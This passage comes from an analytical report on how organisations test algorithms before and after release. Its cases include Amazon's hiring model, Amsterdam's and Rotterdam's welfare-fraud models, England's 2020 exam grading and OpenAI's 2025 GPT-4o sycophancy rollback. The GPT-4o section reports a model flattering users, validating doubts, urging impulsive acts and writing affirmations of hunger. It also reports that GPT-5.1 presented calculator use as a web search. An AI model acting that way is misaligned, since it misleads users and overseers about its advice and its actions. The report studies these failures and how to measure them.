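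The greatest distortion may come from which companies leave records. A company that never studies its effect on users has no embarrassing findings to leak, so it can look more innocent than one that employs researchers and ignores some of what they find. If courts and newspapers punish only companies that do this research, others will learn to avoid it. A senior Meta data analyst told a Tennessee jury that the company shouldn't publish its user research, because a famous leak had shown how others could misrepresent it (Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*). Secrecy protects against this, but it also prevents outsiders from checking how the company interprets its own research.

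### Amazon's hiring model

Amazon abandoned a hiring system after its own staff found that it was biased against women. In October 2018 Jeffrey Dastin of Reuters reported that an Amazon team had spent several years building software to rate job applicants from one to five stars. The models were trained on CVs the company had received over ten years, mostly from men. By 2015 staff had realised that the software did not rate men and women fairly for technical jobs. It marked down CVs that included the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. Engineers corrected for those terms but couldn't be sure that the models wouldn't discriminate in other ways. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017.

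Amazon's recruiting software is a good example of internal testing leading to a decision to stop, but bias was only one reason for that decision. The software also often recommended unqualified people, so Amazon lost little by dropping it. Facebook's new ranking, by contrast, was helping to keep people on its most important product. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, although Dastin's sources said recruiters had looked at its recommendations without relying on them alone.

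The public learned about the project only because people who knew about it talked to a reporter more than a year after it ended. Other companies have probably cancelled products after similar findings without the public finding out, so public records likely understate how often internal tests prevent harm.

### Why organisations abandon algorithms

Public pressure plays a large part in the cases that outsiders hear about. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 campaigns against systems used in policing, health care, hiring, social media and other fields. Organisations had abandoned 24 of the systems and were still using the other 16. A typical campaign began when someone discovered the system or a harm it caused. Critics then gathered evidence, publicised it and confronted the owner, who decided whether to repair the system, drop it or leave it unchanged.

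Most owners who abandoned a system did so voluntarily rather than because of a court order or new law, but often after bad publicity. Two weeks after an Associated Press story about tools that predict child maltreatment, Oregon's human services department decided to end its four-year pilot of one. Owners were less likely to repair or end a system when they handled complaints privately. Some owners first denied the problem. When a user reported harmful advice from a chatbot run by the US National Eating Disorders Association, one of the association's vice-presidents publicly accused her of lying, then withdrew the accusation after other users protested.

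Going to court took longer and cost more. Lawyers for disabled people in Idaho spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on experts to win a settlement over an algorithm that had cut home-care benefits. Campaigners can also do little about a system they don't know exists. Pittsburgh tried out predictive policing for more than a year before the public heard about it.

The 24 abandoned systems don't give a reliable success rate. Johnson and colleagues chose cases with plenty of public documentation, which favours public campaigns over quiet internal decisions like Amazon's. They also counted a product as abandoned if even one customer dropped it, so PredPol counts even though some police departments kept it for years after others dropped it. Few owners publicly explained their reasons, and the researchers suspect that financial forecasts and shareholder pressure sometimes mattered too.

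Even so, the cases help explain why Facebook's researchers had so little influence. Their findings stayed inside the company, where they had to compete with engagement metrics that executives watched closely, and the people affected couldn't use them to apply pressure. An outside audit that the owner has to publish would at least let those people see the findings.

Abandoning a system after release also seldom undoes its effects. In most cases where an organisation had already used the algorithm, Johnson and colleagues found no sign that it reviewed past decisions. Oregon stopped using its screening tool but, as far as the researchers could tell, did not reopen the child welfare investigations it had closed.

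## Systems tested in advance: Amsterdam's welfare model and England's 2020 exam grades

Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to screen applications for welfare benefits. The city tested it for bias, repaired it and tried it on real applicants, then dropped it in 2023 because the results were bad. In 2020, England's exam regulator tested a grading model and published detailed results, but had to abandon the model in the same month that students received their grades. Both bodies did much of what today's evaluators recommend, so these cases are more direct evidence about those methods than a reconstruction of what the methods would have found in PredPol or News Feed.

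### How Smart Check worked

When someone in Amsterdam applies for benefits, a caseworker reviews the application and can refer it to investigators, who may ask for bank statements, summon the applicant or make an unannounced home visit. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019, the city began designing a model called Smart Check to take over the caseworker's initial review. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find problems in a larger share of those cases, and treat different groups fairly. It also expected to save €2.4 million a year.

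Much of what outsiders know about the model comes from Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that obtained the code. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so city staff ran the journalists' tests and sent back the totals. The journalists had to place some trust in those results. The city couldn't exactly reproduce all of its earlier figures, but the differences didn't change the main findings.

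Smart Check used 15 facts about each applicant, including their assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality, age and postcodes, which can stand in for ethnicity. The model used these facts to calculate a risk score and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The developers chose a type of model that lets staff see which facts led to a flag.

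The model learned from about 3,400 past investigations. Staff had labelled more than half of those cases "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. A model trained on so many problem cases tends to overestimate how common they are. The city also admitted that the labels were open to interpretation. If caseworkers had been more suspicious of migrants' paperwork, the model could have reproduced that bias, much as policing software can reproduce patrol habits.

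In 2022 the city ran the model on applications it had received between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts re-examined the ones the model flagged, and their findings had no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than Dutch citizens. It wrongly flagged people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one, although nationality was not one of its inputs. Men were also 14% more likely than women to be wrongly flagged.

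The city ran the same check on its caseworkers, which few organisations do before introducing an algorithm. Unlike the model's errors, the caseworkers' errors fell more often on women and Dutch nationals.

### Four measures of fairness

Evaluators can count wrong flags in several ways, and the results may disagree. These are Lighthouse Reports' figures for the first version of the model:

| Measure | How to calculate it | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
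|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | Everyone flagged ÷ all applicants | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False discovery rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ everyone flagged | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged ÷ all applicants | 17.68% | 13.70% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged ÷ applicants not worth investigating | 43.88% | 25.86% |

The share of applicants flagged is similar to the approval-rate ratio that lenders use, and it does not measure whether the flags were correct. Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on that measure and on both false positive measures, but Dutch applicants had a higher false discovery rate, meaning that a larger proportion of their flags were mistakes.

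Each measure has a reasonable justification. An investigator might care most about the false discovery rate, since equal rates mean a flag is equally trustworthy whichever group the applicant belongs to. An honest applicant might care more about the false positive rate, which is their chance of being wrongly flagged. Amsterdam chose the false positive share to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. It thought the false discovery rate focused too narrowly on efficiency.

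The city had to choose because it couldn't equalise all four. The table implies that a larger share of non-Dutch applicants than of Dutch applicants was worth investigating. Wrongly flagged people made up 17.68% of all non-Dutch applicants and 43.88% of the non-Dutch applicants not worth investigating, so about 40% of non-Dutch applicants were not worth investigating and about 60% were. By the same calculation, 47% of Dutch applicants were worth investigating.

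Now let b be the share of a group worth investigating, w its false positive share and f its false positive rate. Then

f = w / (1 − b)

The false positive share is the percentage of all applicants in a group who are wrongly flagged, while the false positive rate is the percentage among only those who should not be flagged. If two groups have the same share but different proportions of applicants who should be flagged, their rates must differ, unless the model never wrongly flags anyone. If the city had lowered the false positive share for non-Dutch applicants to the Dutch figure of 13.7%, the false positive rate would still have been 34% for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch ones. To equalise the rates at 26%, the city would have had to cut the non-Dutch share to 10.4%, and a larger percentage of Dutch applicants than non-Dutch applicants would then have been wrongly flagged.

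Lighthouse Reports is slightly too pessimistic in comparing this to a game of whack-a-mole, in which reducing one kind of bias always increases another. The share flagged, the false discovery rate and the false positive share can all be equal at once, although in this sample the model would have had to miss a larger proportion of the non-Dutch applicants who needed checking. A perfect model would make no errors, so every error measure would be zero for both groups and only the share flagged would differ. The conflict was serious for Smart Check because more than a third of its flags were wrong.

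The figures of 60% and 47% may be biased, because they depend on what staff considered worth investigating. If staff found fault more readily with a foreigner's application, they would have counted some wrong flags as correct, and every measure based on errors would have made the model look fairer to migrants than it was.

### The repair and the live pilot

The developers tried to remove the bias against migrants by reweighting the training data, which means making some past cases count for more than others. Suppose 50 of 100 past cases with a Western nationality were worth investigating, compared with 70 of 100 with a non-Western nationality. A developer could count each of the 50 as 1.2 cases and each of the 70 as about 0.86, so that both groups contribute 60. The remaining cases would count for less in the Western group and more in the non-Western group, so that each contributes 40. The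 model is then less likely to treat facts that are common among migrants as signs that a case is worth investigating. These numbers are invented, but Amsterdam adjusted its data in the same directions.

The repair almost eliminated the gap between nationalities on the city's chosen measure, but the gap in the false discovery rate grew substantially. Full-time parents had already been more likely than other people to be wrongly flagged, and the repair made this worse, but the city hadn't checked for it. The developers didn't try to correct the bias against men.

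Hilde Weerts, a computer scientist who reviewed fairness methods for the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, criticizes fixes that simply force a number to be equal. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, she says there are "a billion ways" to select equal numbers of men and women, many of which may not achieve what the equality was meant to achieve. The figures also can't show whether a difference between groups is justified.

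Amsterdam's officials were encouraged, particularly because internal tests found the model 20% more accurate than caseworkers. The city wrote in *Researchworthiness*, the model's public entry in the Algorithm Register, that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

The live pilot ran from June to August 2023, according to Lighthouse Reports, although the register gives April to July. Nearly 1,600 applications went through the model, and this time a flag could lead to a real investigation. The city wanted to know whether the model was unbiased and better than its caseworkers, and the model failed on both counts. It increased the number of investigations, but the chance of finding a problem in each one barely changed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be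 wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants. Both biases had reversed, although the developers had tried to correct only the nationality bias.

In late November Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, told the council he was stopping the pilot. Some staff had wanted another 12 months to improve the model. The city estimated it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for advice from the consultancy Deloitte.

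The extra investigations probably happened because the cut-off of 0.56 was too low, since the training data contained far more problem cases than ordinary applications do. The city could have raised it. Nobody has given a good explanation for the reversal of the biases. Chance may have contributed, because there were only 1,600 applications. Suppose that half came from men and that the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women, a difference of about 22%. An unbiased model would still produce a gap at least that large, in one direction or the other, about 15% of the time. If there were more wrong flags in total, chance would be a less likely explanation for the same percentage gap.

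Accounts also differ on whether the city could compare the model with caseworkers during the pilot. Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed each application alongside the model. Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the old screening, so a comparison was no longer possible. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city could tell that the model was treating women worse than men, but not whether caseworkers would have treated those women better. The city could have found out by sending a random half of the applications to caseworkers.

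### Did the testing work?

The Smart Check case can be read as a failure of testing. The repaired model passed its bias test, and the city publicly described it as fairer than its own staff, but the pilot contradicted this within months. If Amsterdam had relied on its tests with past applications, it would have put a biased and ineffective model into regular use. Lenders also do much of their fairness testing on past applications, so a good result there may be less reassuring than it looks.

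The other reading is that the pilot worked as intended. The city tried the model for a few months, measured the results and stopped before the harm could spread. It probably investigated some people needlessly, but far fewer than if the model had run for years. A pilot is a form of staged release, and this one was closer to the textbook version than the AI laboratories' recent launches are.

The second reading describes the whole project better, since the city did stop. But it is much stronger evidence for staged release than for bias testing on old data. The pilot also revealed only the problems that the city was measuring. Lighthouse Reports later found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children.

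Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised the city, had warned before the pilot that reweighting might leave particular combinations of people unprotected, such as women with a migration background. Checking every combination is difficult because the groups become small. Five yes-or-no characteristics produce 32 groups, so 1,600 applications would average 50 per group, with only a handful of wrong flags in each. De Zwart also thought it illegitimate to judge citizens by such predictions at all, and critics of predictive policing share this objection.

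Stopping also had a downside, because Amsterdam went back to caseworkers who, by the city's own analysis, wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, was uneasy that the city had returned to a biased process without deciding to fix it. The city promised a report on its caseworkers' biases but has postponed it several times. Still, nothing in the pilot suggested that keeping Smart Check would have helped, because it was no better at finding problems and had its own biases.

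### The welfare recipients' objection

Amsterdam's Participation Council, whose 15 members include benefit recipients and their advocates, had asked the city to drop the project more than a year before the pilot. Officials first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021. The members persuaded the developers to use fewer facts about applicants and to leave out age, but they remained opposed. In March 2022, two months before the first bias results, they wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. They argued that using an algorithm on everyone was "disproportionate" because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

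The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and Deloitte all approved Smart Check. The recipients' judgement looks much better in retrospect, but it is weak evidence that they could foresee how this model would behave, because people who oppose every such system will be right whenever one fails. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, believed the council would never have supported Smart Check in any form.

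Their argument about proportion doesn't depend on a prediction, though. Imagine 1,000 applications, 30 of them fraudulent, and a model that catches all 30 but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. Investigators would pursue about 49 honest applicants, more than the 30 fraudsters. Smart Check was also looking for honest mistakes, which are more common than fraud, so its real ratio could have been better. But in 2021, before it had spent much on the model, the city could have debated how many needless investigations were acceptable.

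The project summary on Open Research Amsterdam, a website about research in the city, credits the council with "valuable input" but leaves out its request to stop. Someone who read only that summary would probably assume the recipients had approved.

### Rotterdam's four-year pilot

Rotterdam took much longer to stop. From 2017 the city used a model, built with the consultancy Accenture, to rank everyone receiving welfare by their risk of breaking the rules. Lighthouse Reports found that the model used 315 inputs, including age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. Each year, the city selected roughly the 1,000 highest-ranked people for investigation. In 2021, after four years, the project was still a pilot, according to a written question in the Tweede Kamer (2021), the lower house of the Dutch parliament. A pilot with no end date and no standard to meet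 exposes people to the risks of a full launch, even though it sounds more cautious.

The model's code included a script to check whether people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status were too common among the highest scores. Rotterdam confirmed that it had not used the script. But officials say that similar internal assessments did find bias, that they changed the inputs four times, and that they suspended the model in 2021 because they couldn't eliminate it. By then the model had selected thousands of people.

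Journalists at Lighthouse Reports made two copies of the training data, changed everyone in one copy to a man and everyone in the other to a woman, and compared the scores. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to reach the high-risk group. When the journalists did the same with language, people with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely to reach it as people with good Dutch. The city had the model and the data before launch, so it could have run these tests in about an afternoon.

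An even simpler check was to count the young people in the training data. Age influenced the scores more than anything else, and young people scored higher. The data contained only 52 people under 27, when a representative dataset of the same size would have had about 880, so the model's predictions about them were based on very little evidence.

These tests show who the model targeted, but the journalists couldn't calculate its false positive or false discovery rates because Rotterdam refused to disclose which people in the data had broken the rules. The city's own evaluation found the model only 50% more accurate than choosing people at random. In a random sample, about 21% of recipients had broken some rule, and together these figures suggest that roughly two-thirds of the people the model picked had not.

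### England's exam grades in 2020

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's school exams because of the coronavirus. In England these included GCSEs, which students take at about 16, and A-levels, which they take at about 18 and which universities use to choose students. The exam regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to submit the grade each student would probably have got and to rank the students in each subject.

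Teachers graded generously enough that, if their grades had stood, the proportion of A-level grades at A*, the highest, would have risen from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%, according to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020). Some schools were also more generous than others, which would have been unfair to students with stricter teachers. Ofqual therefore used a statistical model to decide how many of each grade a school should get, and used the teachers' ranking of students to decide which students got them.

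For each grade, the model predicted the proportion of a school's students who would get it in a given subject:

c + r(q − p)

Here c is the proportion of the school's recent students who got the grade, and r is the proportion of students whose earlier results were on record. The variable q is the proportion of this year's students expected to get the grade, based on national patterns and their earlier exam results, and p is the same expected proportion for the school's past students.

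Suppose nobody at a school had got an A* in chemistry for three years. National patterns would have predicted A*s for 4% of those students and 5% of this year's slightly stronger class, and every student's earlier results are on record. The formula gives this year's class 0 + (5 − 4), or 1% A*s. In a class of 20, that is a fifth of a student, so the school's best chemist would almost certainly get an A at most, however brilliant their work.

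### What Ofqual tested

Ofqual and the exam boards compared 11 versions of the calculation. They used each version to predict 2019 grades from earlier years' data, then checked how often the predictions matched the grades students had received. The three versions that started from a school's own past results were consistently among the best. For the version it chose, Ofqual reported that more than 90% of predictions were within one grade of the student's actual grade in 51 of 55 A-level subjects. At GCSE, which has more grades, 12 of 22 subjects reached that level.

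Even a one-grade error can harm a student. Someone whose university offer requires three As may lose the place because of one B. Ofqual replied that ordinary exam marking is uncertain too, and that the model matched students' real grades about as often as ordinary marking produces the grade a senior examiner would give.

A more serious weakness was that the test ranked the 2019 students by their actual exam marks. In 2020, teachers had to rank students without exam marks. Ofqual therefore calculated the published accuracy as if every teacher would rank every class correctly. It said so in its report, but had no 2019 teacher rankings to use instead.

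The test also left out a special rule for small classes, where past results are an unreliable guide. To decide how much to rely on the statistics, Ofqual combined the size of this year's class with the number of past students:

H = 1 / (0.5/n₁ + 0.5/n₂)

where n₁ is this year's number and n₂ the total from the earlier years. If H was below 15, the teachers' own grades began to count, and in the smallest classes they decided everything. A school that entered ten students every year had n₁ = 10 and n₂ = 30, which gives exactly 15, so the model set its grades. A school that entered five a year had an H of 7.5 and kept part of its teachers' generosity.

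The rule was statistically sensible, but it tended to favour students in small classes. English private schools generally have smaller classes than state schools, so the rule was likely to favour private-school students. A test on 2019 data that omitted the rule could not have revealed this advantage.

Ofqual checked for unfairness between groups by testing whether the model's errors in five GCSEs and three A-levels varied with the proportion of girls, poor students, ethnic minorities and other groups at a school. The errors hardly varied. In GCSE English language, the model underestimated the share of passes at grade 4 or above by one point at a school with 12.5 percentage points more girls than average. The largest effect was in GCSE history, where the model slightly overestimated results at schools with more poor white students. Ofqual reported that a later analysis of the calculated 2020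 grades also found "no evidence" that the process had introduced bias.

### Why the grades did not stand

Research Live's *Statistics body calls for exam results review* reports that when A-level results came out in August, the model had lowered almost 40% of teachers' assessments in England by one or more grades. Most of the changes were small, with 96.4% of calculated grades within one grade of the teacher's. But a student could see that a formula based partly on other people's results had changed a teacher's recommended A to a B.

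Ofqual later acknowledged in *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* that the process "did not command public confidence". The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* reviewed the grading models used across the United Kingdom. The reviewers concluded that one key cause of the anger was a perception that the models had disadvantaged poorer students, even though the analysis was reassuring on that point (Schools Week's *Watchdog fears public bodies will avoid statistical models following exam grading backlash*).

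The anger had a reasonable basis. Ofqual had tested whether the model was fair on average to groups of students, but a model can pass that test while treating an individual badly, such as the talented chemist at a school with poor past results. Such students are too rare to affect a school's average much. In *RSS calls for more clarity on 2021 exam grade plans* (2021), the Royal Statistical Society criticised the use of a statistical model to estimate individual grades and said the limit on grade inflation had been too low.

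Ofqual could not realistically have run a pilot like Amsterdam's, because all students needed their grades at the same time. It received the data for its analysis of the 2020 results only about a week before publication. But teachers had submitted their grades and rankings in early June. The exam boards could perhaps have calculated provisional results for a few hundred schools in July and asked head teachers which ones looked absurd. That might have exposed the problem of exceptional students at weaker schools in time to add an appeal or an exception for them.

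Instead, each student eventually received the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one (Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020)). That removed the harm to students whom the model had marked down, but it brought back the generous and uneven grading that the model was meant to correct. The proportion of A-level grades at A* was at least as high as the teachers had proposed and nearly double the 2019 figure, and students with cautious teachers could still lose out to equally good students with generous ones.

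## A release that passed current tests: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had far more practice at testing AI than Amsterdam or Ofqual when it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. The update did well on most of the company's checks, but OpenAI withdrew it within days because it flattered people too much. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of its two accounts of the episode.

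Sycophancy means flattering users or agreeing with them even when they are wrong. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. Compliments are the mildest form, but OpenAI said the updated model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats an example from Bloomberg in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger at the request of someone pretending to have an eating disorder.

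### What changed in training

The second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the company updates a model. Staff first train it on examples of good answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model answers many prompts and each answer is scored using several reward signals. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as accuracy, safety and whether users like the answer, and their weights shape how the model behaves.

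The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

For example, a user might plan to put all their savings into a doubtful business, and the model could give a candid reply or a flattering one.

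| | Main signal | User approval | Total with 20% weight on approval | Total with 40% weight on approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid reply | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Flattering reply | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

The flattering reply starts to win once approval has about 29% of the weight. Two changes that each moved 20% of the weight to approval would look harmless when tested separately, but together they would make the model flatter users. OpenAI evaluates the combined model before launch, so it had a chance to notice the problem.

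### The checks before release

OpenAI's offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts, covered maths, coding, chat performance and personality, and the results generally looked good. Separate safety evaluations, which could block a launch, mostly concerned harm by malicious users, although OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide and health. The company reserves dangerous-capability evaluations for frontier models, and red teaming for frontier models and risky new product features. It expected this update to be "fairly subtle", so it may have done neither.

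Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Some said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly reported sycophancy, although staff had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time. Finally, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers they preferred, and how they used the product. These users seemed to like the new model.

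OpenAI therefore had to weigh a few experts' unease against good test scores and satisfied users. It released the update and later said this was "the wrong call". The decision is easier to criticise now that it is clear what the experts had noticed. At the time, "slightly off" could have meant almost anything, and a company that held back every update that drew such a comment would release very few.

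The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from user feedback and internal data that something was wrong. Late that night, staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

### Which conditions failed

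A harm is caught only if someone looks for it, a test can detect it, the result arrives before wide use, and someone acts on the result. The first condition was mostly unmet here. OpenAI's published rules for the model's behaviour explicitly discouraged sycophancy, but no test in the launch process measured it. Researchers at the company were studying emotional reliance, an unhealthy attachment to or dependence on the chatbot, but the launch process didn't yet include that work.

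The A/B test did not meet the second condition because it measured success by whether users approved, and a flattering model tends to do well on that measure. OpenAI had also just trained the model on the same kind of approval. A larger trial with the same measures would only have made the company more confident. Asking users a week later whether they had acted on the model's advice, and whether they regretted it, might have produced a different result.

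The experts warned OpenAI before release, so timing wasn't the main problem. The fourth condition failed in that OpenAI heard the warning and released the update anyway, although the warning was too vague to show what needed fixing. On the three-step scale, OpenAI's process could have flagged sycophancy. OpenAI only had to write a few hundred prompts containing bad plans or false beliefs and count how often the old and new models endorsed them.

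### Tests for sycophancy and emotional reliance

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release, even if A/B results looked good. It also planned an early-testing phase for volunteers. In October 2025, OpenAI published results from two new sets of tests, one for emotional reliance and one for signs of psychosis or mania. Between the August and October versions of ChatGPT's default model, the share of acceptable answers rose from 50% to 97% on emotional reliance and from 27% to 92% on psychosis or mania, as The Decoder reported. Outside experts reviewed more than 1,800 answers and found that GPT-5 gave 39–52% fewer problematic answers than GPT-4o, a smaller improvement over a different baseline. That November, OpenAI made both sets of tests part of its standard review before release.

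OpenAI has since added longer tests in which another model plays a difficult user and adapts to each reply. Graders check every reply, because some problems appear only late in a conversation. Newer models haven't improved steadily. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, reports that 95.3% of GPT-5.2's replies stayed within OpenAI's policy on emotional reliance, compared with 98.5% for GPT-5.4, 91.5% for GPT-5.5 and 95.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In a separate OpenAI test, a new voice model scored 0.82, down from 0.88 for the previous one. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, reports that Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in emotional reliance, mental health and self-harm.

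Anthropic runs similar tests. In June 2026 it reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was much less sycophantic than its predecessor but slightly more likely to give "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging or moralising. A company that tests only for flattery could easily make its model too discouraging in this way. The same month, Anthropic found that its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models had become worse in some ways at discussing suicide and self-harm, and it largely dealt with this by changing the system prompt on its own website. Anthropic said its July tests of Claude Opus 5 found results on user wellbeing comparable to an earlier model's.

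OpenAI faced a choice much like that of April 2025 when it replaced ChatGPT's default models in August 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the share of acceptable replies about self-harm in simulated conversations fell from 96.7% for the old model to 90.1% for the new GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant drop. An experiment with real users showed no increase in bad replies, so the company released the model and said it would investigate why the results differed.

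This seems to conflict with OpenAI's promise not to let good A/B results override other warnings. But the August experiment was better than the one in 2025 because it measured harmful replies directly, not just signs of user satisfaction. How reassuring it was depends on its size, because trials can miss rare harms. With 50,000 replies from each model, even a rise in bad replies about self-harm from 4 to 12 per 100,000 could easily look like chance.

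### Do the tests predict harm?

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, examines how well OpenAI's tests predict a model's behaviour after release. It covers 13 cases in which the rate of some kind of forbidden content, such as hate or sexual material, rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The company's usual tests, built from conversations that earlier models had handled badly, predicted the direction of the change correctly in seven cases and incorrectly in three. In the other three, all about extremism, the scores were tied and gave no prediction.

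The researchers' own method did better, with 12 correct predictions out of 13. They took a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last reply, had the new model write a replacement, and counted the violations. This method would probably have suited the GPT-4o update, because sycophancy was common enough for users to notice within days. An automated search of the new replies can also find problems that nobody has listed. In a retrospective check, one found a new fault in GPT-5.1, which had used its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search.

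But neither kind of test predicted a rise in emotional reliance. The table compares the simulated conversations in the July system card with the researchers' forecasts and with what happened after release. The last two columns give violations per 100,000 replies.

| | Violations in simulated conversations, GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.4 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real use, GPT-5.2 → GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 4.7% → 1.5% | 10.6 | 12.6 → 32.1 |
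| Mental health | 2.5% → 1.5% | 3.1 | 3.5 → 5.2 |
| Self-harm | 4.5% → 2.3% | 5.5 | 5.1 → 3.7 |

GPT-5.4 did better than GPT-5.2 on the emotional-reliance test, but its violation rate in real use was about two and a half times GPT-5.2's. The forecast was too low by a factor of three. Users may have brought different conversations to the new model, and OpenAI may have used slightly different versions of the models in the July tests. One pair of models is also too little evidence to dismiss a test. Still, a better score doesn't guarantee a lower violation rate in practice. The real rate was low, at about one reply in 3,000, but that still amounts to 320,000 violations per billion replies.

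All these figures describe what models write, not whether it harms the people who read it. Platformer considers it an open question how much chatbots trigger or worsen mental illness, and points out that America's mental health crisis began before ChatGPT. The forecasting method also examines one reply at a time, so it can't detect someone coming to depend on a chatbot over several months. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) acknowledges that the method also can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

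When a family sued over the death of an American teenager, OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had encouraged the user to seek help, according to Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release*. A chatbot can do that in some messages and still write something harmful in others. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.1% on emotional reliance in August. If each reply independently had that chance of being acceptable, a conversation with 20 replies would have a 55% chance of containing at least one bad one. Ordinary conversations are much safer than these deliberately difficult tests, but the calculation shows why graders need to check every reply. Even if they counted every bad reply correctly, they couldn't tell from the count whether those replies contributed to a particular death.

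To measure harm, a company would have to assign people at random to different versions of a chatbot for several weeks or months and ask them about their mood, relationships and decisions, much as researchers have done with social media feeds. OpenAI was already assigning users at random in April 2025, but it measured approval and usage.

### How far the comparison with feeds holds

OpenAI tuned a product to users' immediate responses and then judged it partly by those responses, as Facebook had done with its 2018 ranking change. In both cases, the metrics looked good, but some people who examined the product closely were uneasy. OpenAI first said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and critics say the same about engagement-based ranking.

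The signals were different, though. A feed can count an angry comment as success even if the user disliked the post, so asking people what they want to see may help, as Milli and colleagues found on Twitter. Collecting thumbs-up ratings already comes close to asking people what they want. People sincerely liked some of the sycophantic answers, so more satisfaction surveys wouldn't have solved the problem.

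Sycophancy was also much easier to detect than most of the harms attributed to feeds. Anyone could recognise it in a single conversation and post a screenshot, whereas no single post shows that a feed has made a country more polarised. A chatbot that flatters one user hardly changes what other users see, so an A/B test with the right measure would have shown nearly the full effect. This was less true of Facebook's tests, because publishers and political parties changed what they wrote in response to the feed.

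OpenAI was also able to restore the old model within days, whereas Facebook took more than two years to make even a partial fix to its ranking. The quick reversal limited the harm from sycophancy, but a reversal would help less with emotional reliance. If people become attached to a chatbot gradually, there may be no sudden wave of complaints to prompt a reversal, and restoring an older model won't necessarily end the attachment.

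## Impact assessments in practice

An impact assessment can be written before a product has any users, so it is the easiest way to consider effects that take years to appear, such as attachment to a chatbot or a more hostile public debate. In principle, an assessor can list any harm, but the assessments that companies and officials write when required to are a better guide to what assessors would have listed for the older technologies.

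### The Digital Services Act

The European Union has required yearly risk assessments from the largest online platforms since 2023. Under Article 34 of the Digital Services Act, a service with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the "systemic risks" it creates. These include risks to fundamental rights, elections, public debate, public health, minors, and people's physical and mental well-being. The company must consider how the design of its recommender system affects these risks. Article 35 requires it to reduce them with measures that are reasonable, proportionate and effective. The European Commission, which enforces these duties, can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

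Almost every harm attributed to recommender feeds fits somewhere on this list. Unlike OpenAI's criteria, the list doesn't require a harm to be sudden, new or irreversible. But the yearly review covers feeds that people already use, so it is not pre-deployment evaluation. Platforms also have a narrower duty to submit an assessment before launching a feature that is likely to have a critical impact on their systemic risks, as CDE Almería's *European Commission initiates second formal procedure against TikTok* explains.

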